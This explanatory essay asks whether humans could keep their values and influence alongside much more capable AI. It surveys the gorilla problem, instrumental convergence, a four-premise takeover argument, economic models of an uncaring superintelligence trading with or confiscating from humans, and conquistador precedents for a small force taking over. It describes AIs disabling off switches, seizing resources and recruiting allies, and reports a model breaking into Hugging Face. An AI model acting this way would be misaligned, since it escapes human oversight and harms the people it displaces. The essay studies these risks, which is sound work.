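# Can a weaker party keep its values when it deals with a much more capable one?

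## The question and where it comes from

The gorilla problem is the question of whether people can keep control of their own future alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. The name comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about controlling advanced AI. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are still much stronger than people, but their future as a species now depends on what humans choose to allow.

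A weaker party can lose nearly everything to a stronger one that wishes it no harm. Most people wish gorillas well, and some pay to protect them. But people also want land, timber and minerals, and, as Transpolitica remarks, they give no particular priority to supporting eight billion gorillas.

The same question arises wherever one party is much more capable than another: between empires and the peoples they conquer, between adults and children, and perhaps one day between AI systems and everyone. The weaker party may lose its place, keep its place but come to want different things, or keep both its place and its values. The gorillas' case is an imperfect guide to AI because gorillas had no influence on what humans came to want, whereas people build AI systems and, as Russell says, have "some say" over them.

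### Butler, Turing and Good

This worry is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later the author of the satire *Erewhon*, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* argues that people are creating their own successors by giving machines more power and more self-regulation every day, and that in time man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He also saw that this need could end, and joked that nothing would please people more than a fertile union between two steam engines. He closes by calling for war to the death against every machine, and adds that if such a war is already impossible, people's servitude has begun.

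Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, knew Butler's satire and took its idea more seriously. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) quotes a 1951 lecture in Manchester in which he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and put it within the next millennium if it came at all.

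In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism by which a small gap in ability would widen by itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his claim that this would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good still wrote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

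### What a weaker party can lose

A *capability gap* is a lasting difference in how well two parties can plan, invent, persuade, coordinate and act. It differs from a gap in wealth or numbers. When an adult and a six-year-old trade football cards, the adult will come out ahead if he wants to, even if the child owns more cards.

*Values* are what a person or group cares about for its own sake and would act on if able. A woman who visits her brother in hospital because she loves him acts on a value, but if she visits for the inheritance, the visit is only a means of getting it.

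*Displacement* means that the weaker party loses its resources, its say or its life, even if its values stay the same. If rising rents force a tenant to leave the street where he grew up, he still loves the street as much as before but has no say in what happens to it. *Reshaping* leaves the weaker party in place but changes what it cares about. For example, a young doctor joins a hospital chain to help patients and, after ten years under its managers, cares mainly about throughput. *Value preservation* means that the weaker party keeps its values and they still affect what happens, though they may change in ways it would accept. For example, an old man moves in with his daughter, who now runs the household, and the kitchen stays kosher because that matters to him.

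These outcomes are easy to confuse because the people, their commitment to their values, and those values' effect on the world can each survive without the others. A prisoner of conscience is alive and believes what he always believed, but his beliefs change nothing outside his cell. The doctor is alive and has influence, but her employer supplied the values she now acts on. A charity may spend money as its founder's will directs for two centuries after the founder's death. Butler's domesticated humans are well fed and even improving, but they have lost their say. A promise that AI will leave people alive and comfortable therefore doesn't guarantee that they will keep their values or have any influence.

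### Alignment and instrumental convergence

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans value. Russell thinks the usual way of building AI, which he calls the standard model, makes poor alignment likely. In this model, people write down a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a very capable machine will pursue what they wrote. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the wisher always uses the third to undo the first two.

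A goal that leaves something out need not be dangerous if the machine that has it does little. The reason to expect more is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same means. Transpolitica explains it with money. One person wants to travel, another wants to cure a disease, and both do better with more money. In the same way an AI system with almost any goal does better if it

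- has more resources, such as computing power and memory
- reasons better
- is secure against interference
- stays switched on
- keeps its present goal, since a system with a new goal would stop working for the old one.

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

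The inference holds only if the robot plans far enough ahead to foresee being switched off and treats its instruction as all that matters. The same article describes a robot whose goal is to satisfy human values but which is unsure what they are. If a person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot is about to do something people don't want, so it benefits from leaving the switch alone. The strength of the incentive also depends on the goal, which the coffee example tends to hide. The argument is strongest for a machine whose goal is always better served by more resources, whereas a machine whose goal is one cup of coffee gains little from acquiring them.

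### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. A large and lasting capability gap between AI systems and humans will arise.
2. The AI systems' goals will differ from what humans value.
3. The AI systems will be able to prevail when the two conflict.
4. They will have reason to do so.

If all four hold, humans end up in roughly the position gorillas are in now. "Prevail" here means to have what Russell calls power, the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others.

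The conclusion is only as probable as the four premises taken together. Someone who gives each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 66 percent. At 70 percent each, the figure falls to about 24 percent. So two people who both find every premise plausible can disagree widely about the conclusion. Rejecting the argument doesn't make the conclusion false, because there may be other arguments for it.

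The argument also covers displacement but not reshaping. An AI system that changed what people want would meet no opposition, so it would not need to defeat anyone.

### The main doubts

The public dispute is much more about these premises than about what would be good or bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, then compared opposing conclusions about existential risk from AI pair by pair. The guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The sample is one podcast, and software supplied many of the unstated premises, so the study is limited evidence about the wider debate, but its findings fit the exchanges below.

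**Will the gap arise?** Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions. He notes that a search engine has a good memory but can't plan, while a chess program is the reverse, and he expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people. But he rejects Kelly's conclusion. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this hasn't helped them. The premise needs a gap in the abilities that decide who gets their way, so a lead in planning and invention would be enough even if people stayed ahead elsewhere.

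The timing is less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that the estimated dates have moved earlier since. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long led AI research at Meta, said that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs another approach. His doubt is about when AI will surpass people, not whether it will, since he has also acknowledged, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent.

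**Will the goals differ?** The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replies that it could understand them perfectly and have no reason to care, because nobody made avoiding them part of its goal. His reply rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making a self-driving car more capable, for example, doesn't make it start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. The thesis answers Brooks, but it covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Systems that learn from human writing and human correction may end up much closer to human values than a goal drawn at random, or may only appear to.

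LeCun expects engineers to solve the problem. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that AI with explicit objectives and built-in guardrails can be about as safe as air travel. But aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, objects that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues count this among his real disagreements with LeCun.

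**Could AI prevail?** Russell argues that we couldn't just switch off a superintelligent AI, as people often suggest, because it will have thought of that. He compares the suggestion to proposing to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares. LeCun has a better argument that AI would not prevail. As Koçak and colleagues summarise it, everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. That would help a great deal against a single rogue system, but it assumes that the assistants are on their users' side, so it raises the question of alignment again.

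**Would a more capable AI want to dominate?** LeCun's best-known objection is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that produces the impulse to dominate. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his example that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly calls fears of AI domination the projection of "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *The Selfish Machine* uses the objection against the gorilla problem, since natural selection shaped both gorillas and humans but has not shaped AI.

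LeCun is right that we shouldn't picture AI as an ambitious primate with a drive to dominate, but instrumental convergence never relied on that picture. The coffee robot has no ambition, and humans ruined gorillas' prospects without needing a wish to rule them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry challenges the premise more directly. He distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context, from the narrow, context-bound targets of programmed systems, though both are called "goals". If AI systems only ever have narrow targets, they have no lasting goal that survival and resources would serve. Whether that stays true as developers train systems for longer and more independent work is an empirical question that no argument from evolution can settle.

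A stronger party can have a real incentive to seize what a weaker one has and still have stronger reasons not to. It may gain more from trade, as some bargaining models predict, or it may care about the weaker party, as in Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI and people to a mother and her baby.

### Where the gap stands in late 2026

The gap is uneven. Programs beat the world champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2017. AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, now have what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering, the activity that Good's explosion depends on. People still choose what to build, set the tasks and decide when to halt a training run, so in those domains the more capable party works under the direction of the less capable one. That direction has already failed at times. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*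 describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while pursuing an objective. Gardels quotes Russell, who speaks of a gradual "loss-of-control transition" after which people no longer have a say in what happens, and of an earlier point when less time remains than is needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people Russell talks to believe that the earlier point has passed, but this is an informal poll of his acquaintances, and nobody has a good estimate of either length of time.

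## When a stronger party trades and when it takes

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines a rational species that lives among people but is too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thinks people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not owe them justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises. The creatures would keep their possessions only by permission and would have to give up anything people wanted.

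This follows from Hume's view that justice exists because it is useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck people may seize whatever will save them, and a decent man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. In each case the rules of justice do no good, so they don't bind anyone. Hume applies the same reasoning to the weak creatures, because those who wronged them would never suffer for it.

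The passage is easy to reject as an account of what justice requires, since a newborn baby can't resist anyone either and most people think it has rights. But it also suggests a prediction, that the strong will keep to rules only where breaking them would hurt their own interests. Hume says that people already stand in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine they stood in it towards the people he calls "barbarous Indians", and threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. So the kindness he was counting on failed too, and the superiority used to excuse this was partly imaginary. He is more hopeful about women. He thinks men acting together have the force to deny them property, but that women can commonly break up the alliance through social skill and charm.

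*Leverage* is the ability to harm the other party or withhold something it needs. Hume's creatures can't harm their masters, but he doesn't consider whether their masters might need them. A plough horse can do a farmer little harm, but a farmer without a tractor will feed it because he needs it to pull the plough. Economists have modelled both kinds of leverage, which helps clarify how much protection each offers.

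### How much a weak party gains by fighting

Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones, though one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He reasoned that the poorer side has more reason to fight, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the struggle.

In the model, each of two sides divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pool, and their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂, determine each side's share. The first side's share is F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ), where m is the decisiveness of conflict. The higher m is, the larger the share that a given lead in effort wins. Each extra unit of fighting raises a side's share but shrinks the pool, so each side adds fighting effort until the two effects balance.

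*Economics of Conflict*, a survey of such models, analyzes the case in which both sides are equally productive. When m is 1 and the sides don't start out too unequal, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on fighting. Suppose one side has 60 and the other 40. Each spends 25 on fighting, leaving a pool of 50, and each takes 25 from it. The poorer side has spent over 60 percent of its resources on fighting and the richer side about 40 percent. The richer side contributed most of the pool, so the poorer side does better by fighting over it than by adding to it.

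The two sides end up equal only if the difference in their starting wealth is fairly mild. When m is 1, a side that starts with less than a third of the other's wealth puts everything into the fight and still ends up with less than half. But it can do well even then, as a side that starts with 10 against the other's 90 ends up with about 22. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

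The survey adds that the less productive side tends to arm more, because it gives up less output by doing so, and ends up with the larger share. It links this to the fact that for much of history the people who lived best were kings, lords and knights, who specialised in violence or commanded those who did.

All this concerns gaps in wealth or productivity between sides that fight equally well. A capability gap is different, because the stronger party gets more out of each unit of effort. The survey also covers contests where one side, usually a defender, has better odds even when both hold the same weapons. In an illustrative case, both sides have 50, m stays at 1, and the stronger side's fighting effort is multiplied by k. In equilibrium the weaker side fights √k times as hard as the stronger one, but each unit of its effort counts only 1/k as much, so its share is 1/(1 + √k).

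| Stronger side's advantage (k) | Weaker side's spending on the fight, out of 50 | Weaker side's share | Weaker side's income | Stronger side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 45.5 | 9% | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 49.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The paradox holds to some extent, since a hundredfold advantage produces only a ten-to-one split. But at k = 10,000, the weaker side spends 99 percent of its resources on fighting and ends up with half a unit, compared with the 50 it would have had if the two had never met.

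Even these figures probably overstate how well a very weak party would do. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022), a reconstruction of Hirshleifer's equations, points out that all income in the model falls into a common pool that either side can capture. People who can defend their village but can't raid the empire attacking it have less to win than the model assumes. The model also assumes that more effort always adds some resistance, which isn't true of Hume's creatures. No one knows what k would be in a real conflict, and according to the survey, there were no known empirical estimates of how arms turn into wins and losses.

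The stronger side also has a reason to avoid fighting. In every row of the table it ends up with less than the 50 it would have had alone, because half of all the resources go on fighting. If both sides could trust each other to disarm, the pool would be 100. At k = 100, any split that gave the weaker side between 4.5 and 54.5 would then be better for both than fighting. So a large gap in strength doesn't make war likely by itself, but it does lower what the weaker side has reason to accept. The weaker side would rather take 10 than fight for 4.5, even though it would lose four-fifths of what it started with.

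### Better than a fight, worse than never having met

A party's *pre-contact baseline* is how well off it was before it met the other. Its *disagreement point* is what it gets if they reach no deal. In the example just given, the weaker side's baseline is 50 and its disagreement point is 4.5. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which for humans may be worse than life before AI. The argument is an objection to many people's hope that humans and AI will form a mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, because each will need the other.

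In his model, humans and an AI divide a single stock of resources. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, it will give them something only if it gets something back. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the AI's *independence*, the share of its output that it could produce without humans. It also depends on the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, and on the share they need to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on.

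Suppose, for illustration, that these shares are 10 percent and 5 percent, and that the AI would produce 100 with all the resources and human help. If its independence is 0.80, it can make 80 with all the resources and no humans. If it leaves humans 10 percent and they keep working, it makes 90. Both sides would benefit from a deal that gave humans between 10 percent, above which humans gain, and 20 percent, below which the AI gains.

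If the AI's independence rises to 0.95, it makes 95 on its own. It would keep only 90 if it left humans the 10 percent they need, so no deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. In general, such a deal exists only if independence is below a threshold of 1 minus the larger of the two human shares, which is 0.90 here. The larger share counts because a deal must both restore the humans' baseline and keep them working.

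The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. If the AI became a thousand times more productive, the 80, the 90 and the 95 would all grow a thousandfold, and the comparison wouldn't change. So even a huge capability gap wouldn't end mutually beneficial exchange if the AI still needed people. Mohseni expects capable AI to become independent of people, because it could do all human work and robots could take over the supply chain for computing. But he acknowledges that this is an assumption and that new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

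Mohseni also gives the AI a very strong fallback. In the basic model, if talks fail, the AI gets what it could produce with all the resources and no human help, and it loses nothing by taking them. This assumes that AI could win a conflict, which is one of the disputed steps in the pessimistic argument. Mohseni relaxes the assumption by letting humans inflict damage. An uncaring AI will then leave humans above their baseline only if their two kinds of leverage, added together, exceed the share they need. With the numbers above, humans facing a fully independent AI would have to be able to destroy more than 10 percent of what it could produce. Damage worth 20 is a serious threat to an AI that can produce 100 but hardly matters to one that can produce 10,000, so this leverage shrinks as the AI becomes more productive unless the damage humans can do grows with it.

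Even when a good deal for both sides exists, they may not reach it. Mohseni uses a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. A weight between 0 and 1 represents the AI's bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself. Take the same two shares again, set the AI's independence at 0.50, and suppose that humans would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks failed. Mohseni's formulas then give these results:

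- If bargaining power is equal, humans get about 18 percent of the resources and are about a third better off than before AI.
- If the AI's weight is about 0.82, they get 10 percent and are exactly as well off as before.
- As the weight approaches 1, they get 5 percent and are 38 percent worse off than before.

In the last case, the AI would lose almost half its output without people, so it could give them up to 50 percent of the resources without ending up worse off than it would be without them. It gives them 5 percent because that is enough to keep them working, and they accept because refusing would leave them worse off. A mining company that owns every house and shop in a valley can treat its miners the same way, even though the mine would close without them. If the company has also bought the farms their parents lived on, the miners can't go back to farming either. The stronger party's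 need gives the weaker party something to bargain with, but the terms also depend on how badly each side would fare without a deal.

To see how often this matters, Mohseni ran the model on 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in about 62 percent of them, but the bargain left both sides better off in only about 37 percent. He chose the parameter ranges, so these figures aren't probabilities. He also traced one illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all increase. Humans fall below their baseline when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until it reaches 0.67.

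Competition among AIs would help humans. If several AIs want the same human partners, they bid against each other until the winner gains nothing from the partnership and the humans receive the full value of what they contribute. Competition can't raise the human share beyond that value, which shrinks as AI becomes more independent.

Competition among humans has the opposite effect. If several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite that controls such an input stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all. The rest of the population is already below its baseline at 0.50.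 That result depends on his plausible assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. A few companies and governments could therefore keep their leverage while nearly everyone else loses it.

### Why an uncaring ruler might leave people enough

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic, although he accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. He considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when such a system would take everything and when it would do better by holding back. He then weakens the humans' position step by step.

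At first, governments can still punish theft, but they will do so only when they lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. The superintelligence anticipates this, so it buys its zinc on the market when it expects to be punished and steals it otherwise. People would therefore tolerate some small thefts, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

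Next, Thompson removes the power to punish. Several equally strong superintelligences now each control an area, and people can move some of their production between areas. A superintelligence that takes everything gets a lot once but much less afterwards, because people leave. If it takes only a moderate cut, which Thompson calls skimming, they stay. The result is a "market for theft" in which the superintelligences compete by taking less. This works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a rival would steal less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals collude, people have no better option.
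Workers and machines can move, but some property, such as a zinc mine, has to stay where it is.

The third case has a single dominant superintelligence and no exit. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. If the ruler takes everything this year, people have no reason to produce much next year, whereas a steady tax leaves them enough to make producing worthwhile.

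Suppose the stronger party gets 100 once and 5 in every later period if it takes everything, or 30 in every period if it taxes. The better choice depends on the discount factor d, which is the value today of one unit received next period. Taxing is worth 30/(1 − d) in total, and taking everything is worth 100 + 5d/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good if d is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. At d = 0.5, taking everything is better, with a value of 105 compared with 60 for taxing.

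Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. He warns that giving AI short-term goals, which some safety researchers propose to make it less power-seeking, could backfire by making it grab what it can. But even a system that can last indefinitely has reason to hurry if it expects a rival to displace it or its operators to replace it next month, because income in later years is then worth little to it.

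The last case looks the worst for humans because the superintelligence gets only one chance to take from them, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa to argue that nobody can steal what doesn't exist yet. People who expect to be robbed produce only enough to live on. A superintelligence that wants more zinc than that has to pay for it in advance, and it will if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If ignoring people is worth 40 to it and a completed trade is worth 60, it will pay when its discount factor is at least two-thirds.

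Holding back production protects future output but not things that already exist, such as land, ore and sunlight. It also requires people to act together, because if one group produces a surplus, there is something to steal. Thompson presents this as the worst of his cases for humans, but the payoffs he assigns give them more here than under the taxing monopolist, as long as the superintelligence is patient. Being able to stop working puts them in a strong position, provided that nobody can force them to work.

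Thompson concludes that complete confiscation requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail at once. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful AI with the wrong goals must destroy humanity, but avoiding complete confiscation is a modest standard for success. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning describes a rational slave-owner, who would provide food, education and healthcare if they raised output enough. Such people survive, but they lose their resources and their say in decisions. A tax that maximises the ruler's income can leave them far worse off than they were before contact.

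### What human work is worth

The two papers rely on much the same comparison, though they seem to contradict each other. The one-off haul matters little to a very patient AI, so its choice depends on how much it can produce in each period with people at work, compared with how much it can produce without them. Using the earlier numbers, it need only leave people 5 percent to keep them working, so it gains by keeping them as long as its independence is below 0.95. People can match their pre-AI baseline only if its independence is below 0.90. Between 0.90 and 0.95, Thompson would be right that the AI has no reason to destroy them, but they would still be worse off than before it existed, as Mohseni argues.

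They disagree about what happens as independence rises further. Thompson's taxation case assumes that human output stays worth having. In the example, the AI gets only 5 a period after taking everything because the people it robbed stop producing and nothing replaces them. Suppose instead that robots on the same land would earn it 40 a period. Taking everything now yields 100 at once and 40 in every later period, against 30 a period from taxing people. Taxing is therefore worse at every discount factor. At d = 0.9, it yields a total of 300, compared with 460 from taking everything.

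A short-sighted AI might not replace people with robots that took years to become worthwhile, but a patient one would. So Thompson's warning about AI with short-term goals holds while people are more productive than whatever could replace them. Once they aren't, AI with long-term goals may be the greater danger.

In a footnote, Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, it might have better uses for its attention and leave the zinc to them. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something to production. To stay above their baseline through exchange, people must add more than the share they need to get back to it. Thompson's argument is weakest where the resources people live on would also be useful for running more AI.

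AI systems depend on humans for now, but how long this will last is an empirical question that can't be settled with either model. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still requires humans. A system could pass every test of ability and still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

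An AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes that people give AI agents legal freedoms instead of trying to keep them under control. According to Mohseni, Barnett argues there that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. This argument has some merit, because slave-owners want labour and tax collectors want revenue, and an AI that wanted neither would have no reason to enslave or tax anyone.

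Mohseni accepts part of the argument. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, then the mutualism ends when bargaining fails, but humans keep their baseline. Humans end up worse off only if the AI wants something they have or use. Gorillas are in that position because humans want things that gorillas have or use.

So the answer depends partly on whether the AI has an *insatiable goal*, one that more resources always advance, so that by default nothing is left over for others. Unlike the coffee robot, an AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have a use for every farm and river. It might leave people alone for a long time if ore elsewhere were easier to get than ore under a defended city, but it would eventually take the city's ore too.

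Mohseni points out that the harm doesn't require violence, because an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials. Who suffers depends on who owns those resources. If an AI will pay fifty times the usual rent to build data centres on farmland, a farmer who owns her land becomes rich, but her tenant loses his home and everyone who buys food pays more. The model's loss to "humans" is an average, which could include both people who gain and people who lose.

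Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence. He agrees that it would have little reason to steal, but thinks it might harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But their willingness to pay won't help if the AI wants nothing they can offer, so this remedy is least likely to work on a superintelligence that needs nothing from people.

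Another reply is that growth will leave humans needing only a small share of resources. In Mohseni's formula, the share people need to match their baseline is inversely proportional to how productive AI makes their resources. A tenfold increase in productivity lowers it to 10 percent, and a thousandfold increase to 0.1 percent. It seems strange that a civilisation would take the last thousandth from people who once owned everything.

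A small share of a huge economy is still a large amount. If an AI that values only paperclips could make 100 of them but leaves humans 10 percent of the resources, it gives up 10. If it could make a million and leaves them 0.1 percent, it gives up 1,000. The second loss is greater for the AI, though a person might consider that case more generous to it because it keeps a larger share. Mohseni therefore argues that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so. He adds that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only up to a point.

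The reply is much stronger if people keep some leverage. Once productivity has grown more than twentyfold, people need less than 5 percent of the resources to be as well off as they were before the AI came. If it still takes 5 percent to keep them working, an AI that needs their work has to leave them better off than before, even if it holds all the bargaining power. This protection weakens if technology also lowers what it takes to keep people working, and it ends once the AI's independence reaches 0.95. After that, people can only threaten to do damage. In Mohseni's model, with a thousandfold increase in productivity, this threat would be enough if they could destroy slightly more than 0.1 percent of what the AI could produce, compared with more than 10 percent in the earlier example.

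## What happened when unequal societies and species met

In Mohseni's and Thompson's models, a weaker party does worst when the stronger one can easily take what it wants and has little use for the weaker side's work. Historical cases are only a rough test of this, because many early accounts come from the winners and several causes usually acted at once. But their outcomes differed enough to give some idea of which conditions mattered.

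### Three small forces

Some of the most lopsided conquests on record come from one generation of Spanish and Portuguese expeditions. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, says he is not a historian and wrote the essay from encyclopedia pages, though he later read several histories and stood by it.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Mexica, often called Aztecs, ruled an empire of several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000. On his way to the city, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others, most importantly Tlaxcala, a state the Mexica had never absorbed. He entered the capital that November and, in the traditional account, took its ruler Moctezuma hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica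 drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and smallpox then spread through the region. When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies. The city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed his retinue and seized him. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa, killed him, and then ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards didn't finish the conquest until 1572.

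In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the sea trade for Portugal by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, plus local allies, and he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo treats the plan as complete by 1513, which is generous, since Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and the Red Sea route stayed open to his rivals. No epidemic helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. But he only wanted ports, and the large inland states survived.

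Kokotajlo wrote the essay because he thought people wrongly assumed that an AI starting out in one laboratory could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take almost magical technology. The conquistadors won even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. Their weapons were better but far from unbeatable. Their handguns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

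Kokotajlo also doubts that technology was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, and guesses that this came from practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century. The Mexica and the Inca had never dealt with anything similar.

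In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. An invader wins a battle, some onlookers decide that he will be the next ruler, and they fight for him in the next battle. At each step he needs a much smaller advantage than he would need to beat everyone at once. In the discussion afterwards, one participant compared this to an epidemic. Once the advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends less on the advantage than on how many people there are to conquer.

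In the contest models of Hirshleifer and his successors, each side starts with fixed resources, so the models don't account for recruiting during the conflict. Cortés's army grew more than a hundredfold in two years, and nearly all the new soldiers were people he had met on the way.

### Whose war it was

The native soldiers who fought alongside the Spaniards had their own reasons for fighting. The historian Matthew Restall counts the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztec Empire among the "seven myths" of the conquest. The archaeologist David Carballo agrees in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the invasion would have failed without native allies. Tlaxcala alone supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the terrain.

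Restall has since gone further. The traditional story holds that Moctezuma surrendered to Cortés when they met on 8 November 1519. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), an interview about his book on that meeting, Restall says that many of the supposed facts he checked turned out to be inventions some five centuries old. The historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a 2019 review of the book, sets out the alternative:

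- Moctezuma's envoys steered the Spaniards through enemy country to wear them down and observe them.
- The Tlaxcaltecs chose the rest of the route, including a detour to Cholula, where they massacred the city's lords for having gone over to the Mexica.
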